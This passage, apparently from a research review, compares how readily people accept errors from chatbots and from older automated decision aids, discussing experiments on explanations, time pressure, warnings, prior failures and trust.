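How much a person can raise *p* by checking depends on where the contrary evidence is. In the flight simulation, a glance at the gauges raised *p* from a guess to near certainty. The medical students could do the same with slightly more effort by consulting the drug reference. Anyone who followed wrong advice in either experiment had either not checked or disregarded what they saw without good reason.

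People can have the evidence in front of them and still be unable to use it. The readers could see the mammograms throughout, but unaided professionals missed more than half of the cancers that the software had left unmarked. A reader who can't distinguish a tumour from normal tissue in a particular image gains little from looking again, so the absence of a mark from the software may be the best evidence that reader has.

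In the Study 1 puzzles, by contrast, people can refute the chatbot's answer by reasoning from the question alone. Checking the kettle puzzle takes one addition and one subtraction. People working alone got 54 percent of the puzzles wrong, so many evidently don't do the check or don't think of it. Shaw and Nave also gave participants a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The odds of following a wrong answer after opening the chatbot were about three-quarters lower for each standard deviation increase in score.

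Effort may not help at all when the evidence has to come from memory. A person who never noticed the colour of a team's uniform in a film can't work it out by concentrating. Their *p* is no better than a guess, and an adviser with even a modest record of success is more likely to be right. Adopting the adviser's answer is then reasonable if the person remains as unsure of it as the adviser's record warrants. The physicians who searched for evidence had also answered from memory at first, but they could read the studies they found and judge them for themselves.

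Because of these differences, people who follow wrong advice more often can still be using better judgment. Following 65 percent of wrong instructions while accurate gauges are in view is harder to defend than following 80 percent of wrong answers to puzzles that most people fail. Accepting wrong answers about a detail people never knew is even easier to defend.

They also make the older and newer results hard to compare even when both have a baseline. In the older experiments in the table, the evidence against the aid was on a display, on a recording or film, or in a reference that participants could open. In Study 1, participants had to work it out themselves. Any difference between the results for chatbots and alerts therefore can't be separated from the difference between reasoning and looking. If chatbots do make people more accepting of errors, easier checking in the older experiments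 could hide or exaggerate that effect, depending on whether participants checked.

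## Whether natural language itself makes errors easier to accept

A chatbot differs from a warning panel in many ways besides its language, so an experiment to isolate the effect of language has to keep the task and the advice the same and change only how the advice is presented.

Chatbots usually combine fluency, reasons, dialogue and definite recommendations, so a high rate of accepted errors doesn't show which of these features is responsible, or whether any of them is. Suppose software wrongly calculates a tank's volume as 200 litres. It could display only the figure. Putting the figure in a well-written sentence would add fluency, showing the faulty multiplication would add reasons, and taking questions from the user would add dialogue. Telling the user to set the pump to 200 litres would turn the information into a definite recommendation.

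### Explaining the same predictions in different ways

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) came close to such an experiment. ("XAI" is explainable AI, methods for showing how a program reached its output.) In the study, 306 people judged whether the same ten loan applicants were creditworthy. For each applicant, they read eleven facts, such as income and credit history, and gave a first answer, then saw a program's prediction and answered again. The program was right about seven of the ten applicants.

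The groups differed in how they could learn the basis for a prediction. One group saw only the prediction. Another also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, such as a chart of the most influential facts or the smallest change to the application that would reverse the prediction. Two groups got these explanations from a scripted chatbot by choosing questions from buttons and menus. For one of these groups, the chatbot also steered people toward the facts they had said they were relying on. The last group typed questions to an agent built on the language model GPT-4, which ran the same explanation tools and described the results in prose.

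All four kinds of explanation had about the same effect on the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which people adopted the program's answer. It was 31 percent without an explanation and 57 or 58 percent with any of the four. The groups differed more in relative self-reliance, which measures how often people who were right before they saw a wrong prediction kept their answer. It was 0.57 without explanations, 0.29 with the dashboard and 0.11 with the agent. He and colleagues concluded that the more capable conversation had amplified over-reliance.

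The evidence about the agent is weaker than that about explanations in general. Before collecting data, He and colleagues registered hypotheses for only the other four groups. They added the agent group as a follow-up, so random assignment may not have made it comparable with the rest. Its relative self-reliance was significantly lower than the dashboard group's, but not significantly lower than that of either scripted-chat group.

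The scores also depend on few decisions. The program was wrong about only three applicants, so each person had at most three cases that counted toward relative self-reliance. Anyone who initially made the same three mistakes as the program had none, which leaves the ratio undefined. The published averages suggest that the researchers scored such people as zero. In the group with steered chat, people kept 26 percent of their right answers and corrected 52 percent of their wrong ones, yet they ended up right in 55 percent of disagreements. The 55 percent should normally lie between the other two figures, unless zeros from people with no relevant cases pulled both of them down. If so, part of the fall from 0.57 to 0.11 may reflect how many people in each group initially judged at least one of those three applicants correctly.

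A sturdier measure is available, because He and colleagues also report how often each group's final answers were right (accuracy) and how often they matched the program's prediction (agreement). Both figures cover all ten decisions. If *x* is the share of right predictions that people followed and *y* is the share of wrong ones:

agreement = 0.7*x* + 0.3*y*

accuracy = 0.7*x* + 0.3(1 − *y*)

The second line contains 1 − *y* because there were only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected a wrong prediction was right. Subtracting the second line from the first and rearranging gives:

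*y* = (agreement − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6

For the agent group, agreement was 0.89 and accuracy 0.63, so people followed about 93 percent of the wrong predictions. The last two columns of the table show the same calculation for every group. Rounding in the published figures could shift the final column by almost two percentage points.

| Explanation | Switch fraction | Relative self-reliance | Right predictions followed | Wrong predictions followed |
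|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.57 | 76% | 70% |
| Dashboard | 0.57 | 0.29 | 86% | 85% |
| Scripted chat | 0.58 | 0.23 | 90% | 87% |
| Scripted chat with steering | 0.57 | 0.26 | 85% | 85% |
| Language-model agent | 0.57 | 0.11 | 87% | 93% |

These follow rates include people who had already made the program's mistake before seeing its prediction. But people gave their first answers before they saw any advice on that applicant, so the differences between groups are still informative. A dashboard, with no conversation, led people to follow wrong predictions about 15 percentage points more often. Replacing the dashboard with the agent added about 8 more points, while people followed right predictions about as often as before. This is some evidence that the language model made errors in particular easier to accept. However, each group made only 183 decisions with wrong advice (61 people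 times three applicants), so 8 points is about 15 decisions.

He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which an explanation leaves people thinking they understand a system better than they do. The agent group did worst at identifying which facts the program weighted most heavily. Across the experiment, people who said the explanations had improved their understanding also tended to keep fewer of their right answers (a correlation of −0.29). But the correlation was almost the same, at −0.30, for people who correctly identified the facts the program relied on. An illusion of understanding can't explain this second correlation, although following the program's advice may have taught some of these people which facts it relied on.

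The agent group seems to have kept making an effort, contrary to what Shaw and Nave's theory of cognitive surrender would suggest. They spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 34 for the dashboard group, and sent the agent about three messages per loan. They spent some of that time on explanations, because the interface required them to view at least two for each applicant. They also reported slightly less trust in the program than the dashboard group did, though the difference was not significant.

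The agent changed which explanations people used, as well as the form of those explanations. People with scripted chat looked up the general influence of a particular fact about 14 times on average, while people with the agent did so fewer than four times and used other explanations more. Some also asked the agent directly whether it considered the applicant creditworthy, which was a request for a second recommendation that the dashboard could not give.

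### Dialogue

The scripted chatbot is a better test of dialogue than the agent, because it offered the dashboard's explanations in a fixed form. By the calculation above, people followed 87 percent of wrong predictions with plain scripted chat and 85 percent with the dashboard, and none of the published measures of reliance differed significantly between the two. Turn-taking alone therefore seems to have had little effect on reliance, though choosing questions from a menu is a very limited kind of conversation.

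In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) tested a freer kind. They asked 42 people with experience in decision-making jobs to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, the season and the time of day. All participants saw a program's prediction and charts of how each factor contributed to it. The researchers had trained the program on too little data, so it made systematic mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in high winds. Some participants could question a chatbot about the charts, while the others could open a fixed set of written questions and answers. In 16 practice cases, participants learned how far off they and the program had been. They then made predictions for new cases without the chatbot or the written answers.

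The chatbot group's predictions were off by 100.7 rentals on average and the other group's by 97.9. Both groups did better than the program, which was off by 120.6. Both were also asked to identify conditions under which the program made large errors. The chatbot group answered 34 percent of these questions correctly and the other group 31 percent, compared with about 17 percent expected from guessing. None of the differences between the groups was significant.

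Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a much larger sample would change this result, but their data don't rule out a sizeable difference. A 95 percent confidence interval calculated from their test extends from an advantage of about 10 rentals for the chatbot group to a disadvantage of about 15, while participants improved on the program by only 21 rentals overall. The setting was also unusually favourable to scepticism, because participants knew that the program was flawed and saw it fail repeatedly in practice. The researchers did not measure how often people followed a wrong prediction. Their experiment provides no evidence that conversation stops people from learning a program's faults, but it is weak evidence about what happens when people take an answer directly from a chatbot.

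People can also adopt errors from a language model that doesn't converse. In Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, participants imagined buying vehicles for a delivery service. For each of five pairs of SUVs, they had to find which had more cargo space relative to its length. One group used an ordinary search engine that returned links. The other used a tool built on GPT-3.5, which answered each query in sentences but could not refer back to earlier queries. The researchers removed the conversational ability to keep the two tools as similar as possible.

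The last pair included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The model tended to give its cargo space with the rear seats up, but the task called for the space with the seats folded down. On the first four pairs, the groups were about equally accurate, at 92 percent with the search engine and 95 percent with the language model. On the last pair, accuracy was 93 percent with the search engine and 47 percent with the language model. Of the 51 people using the model, all 27 who received a wrong answer chose the wrong vehicle, and the 24 who received a right answer chose the right one.

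Nobody who received a wrong answer went back to check a particular vehicle or measurement. Afterwards, the model and search groups rated their results equally reliable, so the people who had been misled probably didn't know it. The error adoption rate, 27 out of 27, is higher than any rate from the older aids, though the group was small and all the errors came from one question.

The two groups saw different information, so the 46-point gap between the tools does not measure the effect of sentences rather than links. The search engine led people to pages that mostly gave the right cargo space. If those pages had all repeated the model's mistake, the search group might have done just as badly. The experiment does establish that people can accept a language model's errors wholesale without any dialogue.

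### Reasons

Explanations made people follow the loan program more, which suggests that a chatbot's errors could persuade people because they come with reasons. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) tested this by removing the reasons and keeping the recommendation. Its 1,269 participants considered whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Before answering, they read advice that ChatGPT had written in December 2022, when it would still argue for either side.

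Some participants read ChatGPT's recommendation with its argument, while others read only the recommendation sentence, word for word. The researchers attributed the text either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor". The table gives the share of people who judged it right to push the stranger.

| Named source | Argument included | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Difference in points |
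|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% | 59 |

The advice had a large influence in every version, and the argument did not increase it. ChatGPT's influence was smaller with the argument, but not significantly so in any comparison. Participants evidently noticed the argument, because they rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible with it (3.95 against 3.29 on a scale from 0 to 6).

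Krügel and colleagues think people find moral dilemmas so uncomfortable that they welcome any advice that settles them, and then look for a justification. As evidence, they point out that people who followed the reasoned advice found the same text more plausible when it was attributed to ChatGPT (4.31) than when it was attributed to a moral advisor (3.79). These participants had rated ChatGPT lower as a moral authority, so they may have compensated by crediting its argument. The researchers recommend teaching people about ethics and the limitations of chatbots. This may not be enough, since *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that wrong advice from a model still misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

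A moral dilemma has no agreed answer, so the experiment measures how much advice influences people, not whether they accept errors. It probably overstates that influence, because the analysis excluded people who could not later identify what the advice had been, and they were presumably more likely to have paid little attention to it. Reasons may also influence people differently when people can check them, as they could with the tank's volume but not with an argument about sacrificing a stranger.

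Where AI advice has right and wrong answers, explanations can lead people to follow it more often without helping them judge it better. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people either followed right advice or rejected wrong advice in 61.8 percent of decisions when they saw only the AI's overall recommendation, and in 63.9 percent when they also saw an explanation in natural language. The experiment's conditions differed in how often people followed the AI but not in how well they told right advice from wrong, so the higher percentage doesn't indicate better judgment.

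The score rose because the AI was right 75 percent of the time. Suppose an explanation makes people *d* percentage points more likely to follow any piece of advice, whether right or wrong:

change in score = 0.75*d* − 0.25*d* = 0.5*d*

By this formula, the gain of 2.1 points corresponds to following about 4 percent more of the advice, including the wrong advice. If the AI had been right only half the time, like the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's Study 1, the gains and losses would have cancelled out. The same increase in compliance can therefore raise the score in one experiment and have no effect on it in another.

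*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found even less effect on people's self-reports. Participants received AI advice with one of two kinds of explanation or with none. After wrong advice, their average confidence in their decisions was 5.76 and 5.59 out of 7 with the explanations and 5.70 without. Overall, neither the presence nor the kind of explanation significantly affected their confidence or how much they said they relied on the AI. Self-ratings can miss changes in behaviour, though. In the loan experiment, participants followed the program far more when they had explanations, although their general trust in it hardly differed.

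### Fluency and hidden uncertainty

None of these experiments isolates the effect of fluency. ChatGPT's one-sentence advice about the trolley was as well written as the full argument, and the loan experiment didn't test badly written explanations. But fluency isn't necessary for people to give a language model's advice a lot of weight, since the students in Fu and Hanaki's study did so when ChatGPT supplied only a number.

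An experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) comes closer to comparing sentences with numbers. Participants solved reasoning puzzles with the help of AI predictions. Some predictions came with an explanation written by a language model, and others came with the estimated probability that the prediction was right. When a prediction was wrong, participants recovered from it 16.2 percent of the time with the explanation and 37.5 percent of the time with the probability. When it was right, they agreed with it 84.2 percent of the time with the explanation and 75.8 percent of the time with the probability.

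The difference in recovery is large, but the comparison across all four forms of support fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = .055). The written explanation and the probability also differed in content, because people can see from a low probability that the prediction may be wrong, whereas an explanation gives them reasons to believe it. People may therefore have accepted more errors with the written explanation because it lacked a warning, not because it was in prose.

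Spatharioti and colleagues tested such a warning in a second experiment, in which 120 people chose between SUVs. All of them used the same language model, which gave the same text in reply to the same query. One version of the tool showed measurements in red if the model had produced them with low probability. Another also showed the other measurements in green, and a third used no colours. On the last pair of SUVs, where the model's first answer was often wrong, 26 percent of people chose correctly without colours, 53 percent with red alone, and 58 percent with both colours.

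The colours worked mainly by prompting people to ask again. Among those who had asked for the whole comparison in one query, 15 of the 31 who saw colours made a meaningful follow-up query, compared with 2 of the 19 who did not see them. The sentences were equally fluent in every version, so fluency did not stop people from doubting an answer once something drew attention to its weak points. However, the researchers had ensured that follow-up queries returned accurate measurements and that the red marks appeared where mistakes were likely. In ordinary use, a model's confidence is a less dependable guide to where its mistakes are.

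Information about confidence also helps people use older aids. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots flew simulated approaches with software that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the software was overall, while the other half saw continual updates of its confidence. Pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

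These results support Ibrahim and colleagues' premise that hidden uncertainty makes errors easier to accept, but in older aids as well as in chatbots.

### Definite recommendations

A flight-simulator experiment from 2001 compared aids that describe a situation with aids that tell a person what to do about it. Over 20 approaches, nine pilots dealt with ice on the aircraft without an aid, nine used a status display, which reported the aircraft's condition, and nine used a command display, which told them how to respond. Accurate information from either display helped. Inaccurate information made pilots perform worse than those without an aid, and the harm was greater with the command display and also greater when the icing condition was unfamiliar.

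This suggests that people accept errors more readily when software gives instructions than when it reports facts. But McGuirl and Sarter did not replicate the difference between the two kinds of display, and the original study had only nine pilots in each group, so its result could easily have been due to chance.

A chatbot can either report a fact or give a verdict, depending on what the user asks. In Spatharioti and colleagues' first experiment, participants could ask for the 4Runner's cargo space, as if reading a status display, or paste in the whole question and let the tool choose the vehicle. Of the 30 people who sent the language model a single query about the last pair of vehicles, 23 got a wrong answer, and most of those had copied the question from the screen. All 11 people who sent four or more queries got accurate measurements and chose correctly.

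People who asked the model narrower questions received no errors, so they had not shown any special resistance to them. The way people phrased a query affected whether they saw the mistake at all. Natural language may have contributed by making it easy to hand over the entire decision. Out of five possible elements (two vehicles, two measurements and the calculation), queries to the language model included 3.4 on average and queries to the search engine 1.8. People using the model also finished each choice in less than half the time, about 1.6 minutes compared with 3.4. Some of the harm from a chatbot could therefore come from more exposure to errors, even if people accept a given error no more readily than they would from another source.

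The trolley experiment shows that a recommendation without an argument can change people's judgments, at least where they have no way to check it. Every participant received a recommendation, so the experiment can't show whether the argument alone would have had the same effect. The effect was weaker in the loan experiment, where people could work out the task for themselves. Without explanations, they adopted the program's prediction in only 31 percent of the cases where they disagreed with it.

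In any case, a definite recommendation can't be what sets chatbots apart, because many older aids, including Skitka's, gave one too.

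## Whether the same conditions raise and lower error acceptance

If people accept a chatbot's errors for the same reasons they obey a faulty alert, the same conditions should make both more likely. Researchers have studied several possible influences, including whether people have seen the aid fail, how hurried they are, what warnings they receive, and how much they trust AI.

### Seeing the aid fail

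Some of the best older evidence comes from *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, in which Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a valve leaked or a sensor broke, an alarm came on, and the student had to identify the fault and order the right repair. An aid suggested a diagnosis, which students could check by clicking on tank levels, flow readings and graphs. Most faults took two to four readings to confirm. The researchers told the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

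In the first experiment, the aid gave 42 students 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Eighteen of the students (43 percent) followed the wrong diagnosis. Only one of another 14 students, who worked without the aid, misdiagnosed the same fault. The wrong diagnosis therefore lowered accuracy by 36 points, from 93 to 57 percent. This loss is within the range for other older aids.

The aid came in three versions. One gave only a diagnosis, another also listed the actions to take, and the most automated one carried out the whole repair once the student agreed. In that order, 43, 50 and 36 percent of students followed the wrong diagnosis. These differences were not statistically significant, though with 14 students per version only a very large difference would have been.

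The second experiment tested how experience affected 88 students, all using the most automated version. Half of them first received a wrong diagnosis. Every student then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. The table shows how many followed that last diagnosis.

| Earlier experience | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
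| One failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

A single earlier failure reduced commission errors from 20 to 5 percent. The difference was significant, although it was based on only 11 errors. The number of correct diagnoses had no significant effect, so there was no sign that a longer run of good advice made students more likely to accept bad advice.

The aid's early failure affected students' checking for longer than it affected their trust. Their trust fell sharply but recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses. Over the four blocks of the longer session, they looked up 97 percent of the readings needed to confirm the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92 percent for students who had not seen it fail.

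Manzey and colleagues also summarise two experiments with a similar life-support task, which Bahner and colleagues published in 2008. In one, 21 percent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and in the other 75 percent did. People who had never seen the aid fail, for example in training, were more inclined to rely on it without checking properly. Because one research group got rates from 20 to 75 percent with much the same task, the effect of a condition within an experiment is a better guide than the overall rate.

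The closest test with generative AI measured what people would pay to use a tool, not whether they adopted its errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool trying to draw ten diagrams from written prompts. The tool failed on one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, which would earn them 50 cents for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and got to use the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth.

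Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. People therefore relied less on the tool when they had seen more errors, as they did with the older aid. But the adjustment was small. For someone who cares only about the average payoff:

value of using the tool = chance of success × 50 cents

If people expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, it would be worth 45, 35 and 25 cents to them. Their bids fell by 6 cents while this value fell by 20. Those who had seen nine successes out of ten bid far less than this value, while those who had seen five bid only slightly less. Some participants may have bid less because they had to write their own prompts and doubted their ability to do so. Others may have disliked the risk of paying for nothing.

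Anthis and colleagues also varied which diagrams the tool got wrong. They expected failures on simple diagrams to discourage people more than failures on complex ones, because a tool that fails at something easy seems unpredictable. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, but the difference was not significant. Other researchers had found that people judge a program less accurate after it makes a mistake on an easy task.

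A high bid in the experiment does not imply that the bidder would accept the tool's errors, because someone who pays to use a tool may still reject a bad result. The demonstration also identified every failure, whereas an ordinary chatbot user may never learn that an answer was wrong.

### When half the answers are wrong

The effect of a single failure on the engineering students suggests that chatbot experiments could understate how readily people adopt errors in ordinary use. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, so participants could catch a mistake early and become wary for the rest of the session. When a chatbot is seldom wrong, most people who encounter an error have not recently caught another.

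A rough calculation gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose someone asks a chatbot seven questions and each answer has a probability *e* of being wrong. For the question in position *k*:

chance that no earlier answer was wrong = (1 − *e*)^(*k* − 1)

Averaged over the seven questions, this is 28 percent when half the answers are wrong and 86 percent when one in twenty is. Now suppose the person behaves like the students in the second life-support experiment, adopting 20 percent of errors before meeting one and 5 percent afterwards:

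half of answers wrong: 0.28 × 20% + 0.72 × 5% ≈ 9%

one in twenty wrong: 0.86 × 20% + 0.14 × 5% ≈ 18%

The same person would be twice as likely to adopt a given error when errors are rare, but would still adopt fewer errors in total because there would be far fewer of them.

This calculation assumes that people notice the errors. The engineering students found out about them because the warning light stayed on after a wrong repair. In Study 1, nobody told participants which answers were wrong, and many seem not to have noticed. Unnoticed errors can't make people wary, so the understatement may be small. In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave told some participants after each puzzle whether they had been right, and those participants rejected more of the chatbot's errors. But those participants were also paid for correct answers, so feedback may not have been the only cause.

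### Time pressure

People who accept advice to save effort should accept more of it when they are in a hurry, and the theory of cognitive surrender predicts the same. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results for older aids, citing a 2008 study in which time pressure made people depend more on automation and a 2022 study in which it made them rely on it less.

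Their own experiment involved 28 pathology professionals, who examined images of tissue and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. They judged 20 images alone and then, at least two weeks later, judged them again with an AI program's estimate. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half the images. The program analysed images and reported a percentage, so it resembles older numerical aids more than a chatbot. It was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial mistakes on the rest. The researchers did not plant these mistakes.

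An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 percent, a threshold that matters for DNA testing. In 38 of 560 cases (7 percent), an expert who had been right without help was wrong after seeing a wrong estimate from the program. This happened in 19 of the 280 cases with the countdown and 19 of the 280 without it, so time pressure did not change how often the program's errors overturned correct judgments.

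It did change how far the experts moved. Rosbach and colleagues measured this with a variant of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

When the final estimate lies between the first estimate and the advice, this measure equals the ordinary weight. It averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small but significant increase. That increase does not necessarily move anyone across the threshold. At these average weights, an expert who first says 40 percent and then sees the program's estimate of 20 percent would end at about 30 percent without the countdown and 29 percent with it, both above the 25 percent threshold.

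The experiment had no group that judged the images twice without the program. Experts can disagree with their own earlier estimates, just as some physicians in McKibbon and colleagues' experiment changed their answers without searching for anything. Some of the 38 reversals may therefore have had nothing to do with the program.

In their Study 2, Shaw and Nave tested how time pressure affects people who can consult a chatbot. The 485 participants solved the same seven puzzles as before, but 228 of them had only 30 seconds for each one. Every participant could consult the chatbot on six puzzles and had to solve one, at a random point in the sequence, alone. The time limit reduced accuracy on the solo puzzle from 47 to 33 percent.

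The time limit had little effect on how people treated the chatbot's errors. Those who opened the chatbot followed 72.3 percent of its wrong answers with the limit and 74.6 percent without it. People opened it about equally often, on 50 percent of the puzzles with the limit and 54 percent without it. They followed its right answers less often with the limit (67 percent, compared with 80), perhaps because some ran out of time. If so, running out of time should also have reduced the number of wrong answers they followed, so acceptance of errors may have risen slightly among people who finished. But the drops for right and wrong answers did not differ significantly, so this is only a possibility.

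An analysis of all three of their experiments seems to contradict this result, finding that time pressure roughly tripled the odds of cognitive surrender (odds ratio 3.19, *p* = .044). The approximate figures below show where the ratio comes from. They cover puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong.

| What people did | No time limit | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong answer | 76% | 80% |
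| Rejected it and solved the puzzle | 18% | 6% |
| Rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong | 6% | 14% |

Under time pressure, the odds of following the chatbot's wrong answer rather than rejecting it and solving the puzzle rose from about 4 to 1 to about 13 to 1. The share of people who followed the chatbot rose by only about 4 percentage points. Most of the apparent increase in surrender came from fewer people solving the puzzle in time, an effect that time pressure also has without a chatbot.

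The harm from wrong answers did not clearly increase either. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy when it was wrong was 20.4 percent without the time limit and 12.1 percent with it. The loss relative to their accuracy on the solo puzzle shrank from 26.5 points to 20.5 with the limit, but it grew from 57 to 63 percent as a share of the right answers they would otherwise have given. For both kinds of aid, time pressure made people less accurate on their own but did not clearly make them adopt more errors.

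### Warnings and other interventions

The students in Manzey and colleagues' study mostly followed the warning. In the first experiment, they looked up more than 90 percent of the readings needed to check the aid's diagnoses, although they did so less thoroughly when a check took more steps. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading that could have exposed it. They spent no longer on those readings than usual, while the students who caught the error slowed down when the readings did not match the diagnosis.

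In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation just after the final decision and asked students what they had seen. Six of the 11 who made the error had not checked everything. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report the readings. Three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the wrong diagnosis, but the flow was much lower. Only one student knew about the contradiction and followed the aid anyway.

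So a warning can persuade people to look at the evidence without ensuring that they take it in. This may partly explain why reminders to verify did not significantly help Skitka's students. Explaining the possible errors beforehand worked better, as did the real failure that the engineering students experienced. But no experiment has compared all these remedies on the same task.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three ways to help people judge when to rely on a language model's advice. They recruited 400 people online to answer two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. People answered each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. About half of the advice was bad. One group saw the advice unchanged. Another saw it with a disclaimer reminding them to verify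 the information. A third saw it with red or pink highlighting on words that the model had generated with low probability. The last group saw an argument with the answer left out, so they had to infer which answer it supported.

To take account of both helpful and harmful advice, the researchers calculated a ratio:

appropriate reliance ratio = share of helpful advice followed / share of harmful advice followed

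A ratio of 1 means that people follow helpful and harmful advice equally often. A higher ratio is better, but it can rise even when people get no better at telling good advice from bad. If people follow 80 percent of helpful advice and 60 percent of harmful advice, the ratio is 1.33. If both shares then fall by 20 points, the ratio rises to 1.5, although the gap between them is still 20 points.

On the logic questions, the highlighting and the unstated answer both significantly reduced the share of wrong advice that people followed. They also reduced the share of right advice that people followed, though not significantly, and neither significantly improved the ratio between the two. Only the disclaimer significantly improved that ratio. People who saw it followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice.

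The disclaimer's success may be a fluke. It had a *p*-value of .04, and the researchers made 36 such comparisons without correcting for their number. They tested three remedies on three measures, once for the logic questions and at three levels of reliance for the jars. Even if no remedy worked, nearly two of the 36 comparisons would, on average, reach significance by chance. None of the remedies, including the disclaimer, improved the ratio for the jars. The disclaimer appeared on both good and bad advice, so it could help people tell them apart only by prompting them to think again.

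In the jar-estimation task, some remedies clearly made people rely less on helpful advice. When the advice left out the final number, people were less likely to move their estimates toward it at all, even when doing so would have improved them. Highlighting made people less likely to adopt helpful advice in full.

Seeing a failure made the engineering students check more without taking significantly longer over each diagnosis, while most of the remedies for the language model made people rely less on good advice as well as bad. This difference may depend on whether people can check the advice rather than on whether it comes from a chatbot. The students could settle any doubt by looking at the readings. Bo and colleagues' participants had no such evidence, and they answered only 36 percent of the logic questions correctly on their own. People who become more suspicious but cannot check the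 advice can do little except follow less of it, good or bad. The coloured warnings in Spatharioti and colleagues' experiment worked better, and people there could ask the model again and get accurate measurements.

### Trust, reasoning ability and other traits

In Shaw and Nave's experiments, trust in AI was the most consistent personal predictor of following the chatbot. In Study 1, the odds of following a wrong answer were about 3.5 times higher for each standard deviation increase in trust. In Study 2, people with more trust again followed the chatbot more often, whether or not they had a time limit. The pattern is similar for older aids, since Skitka's students followed more wrong instructions if they believed the aid made them more accurate.

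Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles, so it is unclear whether trust led people to follow the chatbot's answers, or whether following them and assuming they were right raised people's trust. Trust and behaviour can also diverge. In the life-support experiment, students regained much of their trust in the aid but kept checking it.

Fluid intelligence and need for cognition, a liking for effortful thought, seemed to protect people. Across the three experiments, a one-standard-deviation increase in fluid intelligence reduced the odds of following a wrong answer, as opposed to rejecting it and solving the puzzle, by 63 percent. The same increase in need for cognition reduced those odds by 54 percent. These figures have the same weakness as the result for time pressure. People who reason well solve more puzzles anyway, so they may reject the chatbot's answer because they already know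 the right one, not because they are more sceptical of advice.

In Study 2, neither trait significantly predicted whether people followed the chatbot. But that analysis combined the chatbot's right and wrong answers. Someone who can tell them apart will follow more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones, and the two effects can cancel out. Study 1 also measured the need for cognitive closure, a preference for definite answers over ambiguity. People who scored higher followed the chatbot more often once they had opened it (odds ratio 2.11).

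Research on older aids has also asked whether some people are generally prone to complacency, and the evidence conflicts. In Bahner and colleagues' experiments, people who followed the wrong diagnosis had tended to check the aid poorly all along. But in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, students who later made the error had spent as long on each reading as the others while the aid was still right, so the time they spent did not predict the error. The researchers still suspect that people differ in their susceptibility, because only a minority of students in the second experiment made the error even though almost all neglected some checks. They did not measure reasoning ability or need for cognition, so we can't tell from their results whether these traits, which seem to protect chatbot users, would have protected the students.

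Confidence may also matter. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts relied slightly less on the program when they had been more confident in their unaided estimates. Experts who were more confident while using the program relied on it more, but this second result is hard to interpret because agreeing with the program may have made them confident.

### How the conditions compare

Researchers have tested some conditions with both chatbots and older aids, and the results mostly agree. This fits the view that chatbots produce the same automation bias as older aids, but it is weak evidence for a shared cause, because people sensibly rely less on any source after seeing it fail and more on any source they trust. Time pressure could have provided a stronger test, since the effort-saving and cognitive surrender explanations both predict that hurried people will adopt more errors. Neither the pathology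 experiment nor Study 2 clearly found this.

| Condition | Older or non-chatbot aids | Chatbots and other generative AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the aid fail | One failure cut later commission errors from 20% to 5% | More failures lowered bids to use a tool | Alike in direction, but error adoption untested for generative AI |
| A longer run of correct advice | No significant effect | No matching test | Untested on one side |
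| Time pressure | Mixed results; in pathology, more weight on advice but no more reversals | No reliable change in following wrong answers | Alike in the two 2026 experiments |
| General reminders to check | No significant effect on Skitka's students | A disclaimer helped on one of two tasks | Possibly different, but the chatbot result is fragile |
| Efforts to increase scepticism | More checking after a failure, with no significant loss of time | Less reliance on bad advice, and sometimes on good advice | Different, perhaps because only the older task allowed conclusive checks |
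| Trust in the aid | More wrong instructions followed | More wrong answers followed | Alike |
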